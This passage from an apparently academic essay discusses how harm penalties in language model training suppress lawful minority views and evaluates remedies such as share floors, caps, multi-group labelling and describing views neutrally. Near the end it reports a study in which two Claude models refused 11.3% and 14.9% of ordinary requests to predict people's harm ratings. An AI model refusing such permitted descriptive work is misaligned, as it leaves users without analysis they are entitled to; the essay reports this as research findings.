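Some designers may accept a loss of lawful dissent in order to suppress prejudice. One argument for doing so is that a prejudiced person speaks to a limited number of people, while one model may answer the same question for millions. Rauh and colleagues point out that a stereotype can harm the people it describes even if they never read it. People who hold view C, by contrast, can still argue for it elsewhere.

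Welbl and colleagues say that a language model has no identity, so they do not consider it safe for one to use reclaimed slurs, even if members of the targeted group can. They acknowledge that this would be wrong for some applications. Their argument supports keeping a slur out of a model's answers, but not removing the group's writing from its training data. Rauh and colleagues warn that labelling every document with a reclaimed slur as harmful is likely to make a model worse at the language that surrounds the slur.

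The opposing argument is that authorities have often classed dissent as harmful. In 1954, for example, the US Post Office refused to carry an issue of the gay magazine *ONE* because it considered it obscene, and the Supreme Court overturned the decision in 1958. Rauh and colleagues also note that definitions of harm tend to reflect the cultural norms of the people who write them. A model trained on the harm labels of the 1950s would have suppressed support for what many people now regard as a basic right.

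Removing views without saying so also misinforms people about what others think. In the forward KL row of the first table, C appears in about one answer in 20, although about one person in seven holds it. People who hold C may think they are nearly alone, and their opponents may see no need to answer them.

A model that answers millions of people would spread a false impression of consensus as widely as a prejudice, so its reach alone can't settle the dispute. The case for suppressing D is stronger because each answer that expresses D can do harm and because most people would recognise D as a denial of rights. That case doesn't extend to C. The hard cases lie between the two, such as the survey question on whether employers should favour a country's own people over immigrants. In those cases, a developer should need more than a moderate harm score before reducing a view's share.

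### Testing the remedies

A developer can set a floor, a minimum share of the model's answers for a named lawful view. In our example, a floor of 15% for C and a cap of 1% for D give 54.5% A, 29.5% B, 15% C and 1% D, whatever the classifier's score for C. The floor should be based on the view's share in the survey, because a fixed floor of 5% would more than double the share of a view that 2% of people hold.

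However, a floor protects only the views someone has set it for. Suppose 10% of people would end the programmes to save money, and another 5% would end them because they think the state should not support any religious group. If the classifier scores the first reason at 0.1 and the second at 0.7, C's average score is still 0.3. Under reverse KL, the model can meet the 15% floor by giving the first reason 13.3% of the time and the second 1.7%. The second group has then lost two thirds of its share, and checking the floor would not reveal the loss. As with a cap, checking a floor takes many samples, about 2,200 to measure a 15% share to within 1.5 percentage points.

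Another remedy is to have several groups, including the people a view targets, label what is harmful. This can correct errors by outsiders, but members of a group often disagree. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected the moderation test's slur labels from 21 people in the targeted communities. Agreement within each community was between 0.06 and 0.21, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance, compared with 0.49 among the raters who judged toxicity for Welbl and colleagues.

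The rule for combining the groups' votes matters as much as who takes part. If a majority in any one group can ban a view, small panels will ban some views by chance. Suppose 30% of people in each of 22 groups consider C harmful, and six people from each group vote. The chance that at least four of the six object is 7% in any one group, but about 80% in at least one of the 22. If a ban instead requires a majority in every group, a single group in which D is popular could prevent the developer from labelling D as harmful. Larger panels make accidental bans less likely, but the developer still has to choose a rule and defend it.

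Developers could also report how much opinion they removed from each group, separating answers they had labelled harmful from the rest. In the two invented groups above, 11.5 of the first group's 20 lost points and 3.3 of the second's 7.7 came from a view nobody had labelled harmful. An overall figure would hide this difference between the groups, as in Wu and Bodhwani's example of two groups with reversed answers.

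This remedy seems the easiest to adopt because it doesn't require people to agree about harm. But it doesn't restore any views, works only on questions with survey data, and is imprecise for small groups.

The last remedy is to describe a view instead of voicing it, as in the earlier example of reporting D's 8%. This resolves much of the objection about misinformation if the percentages are accurate. But the description contains nearly the same words as the prejudice, so a classifier that flags counter-speech may flag the description too. The developer should test the classifier on neutral reports of D before using it in a penalty.

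Some models may also refuse to describe sensitive judgments. When Li and colleagues asked 13 general models to predict people's harm ratings, 11 never refused, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 11.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4 refused 14.9%. Predicting a rating differs from reporting an opinion, but in both tasks a model has to state what people think without endorsing it.

The assistant also treats views unequally if it argues for popular ones but only describes unpopular ones. If it argues for A in its own voice but mentions C only as something 15% of people believe, users may think C is less respectable than A. On contested questions, the assistant can avoid this by describing A, B and C in the same way and giving the share of survey respondents who hold each view.
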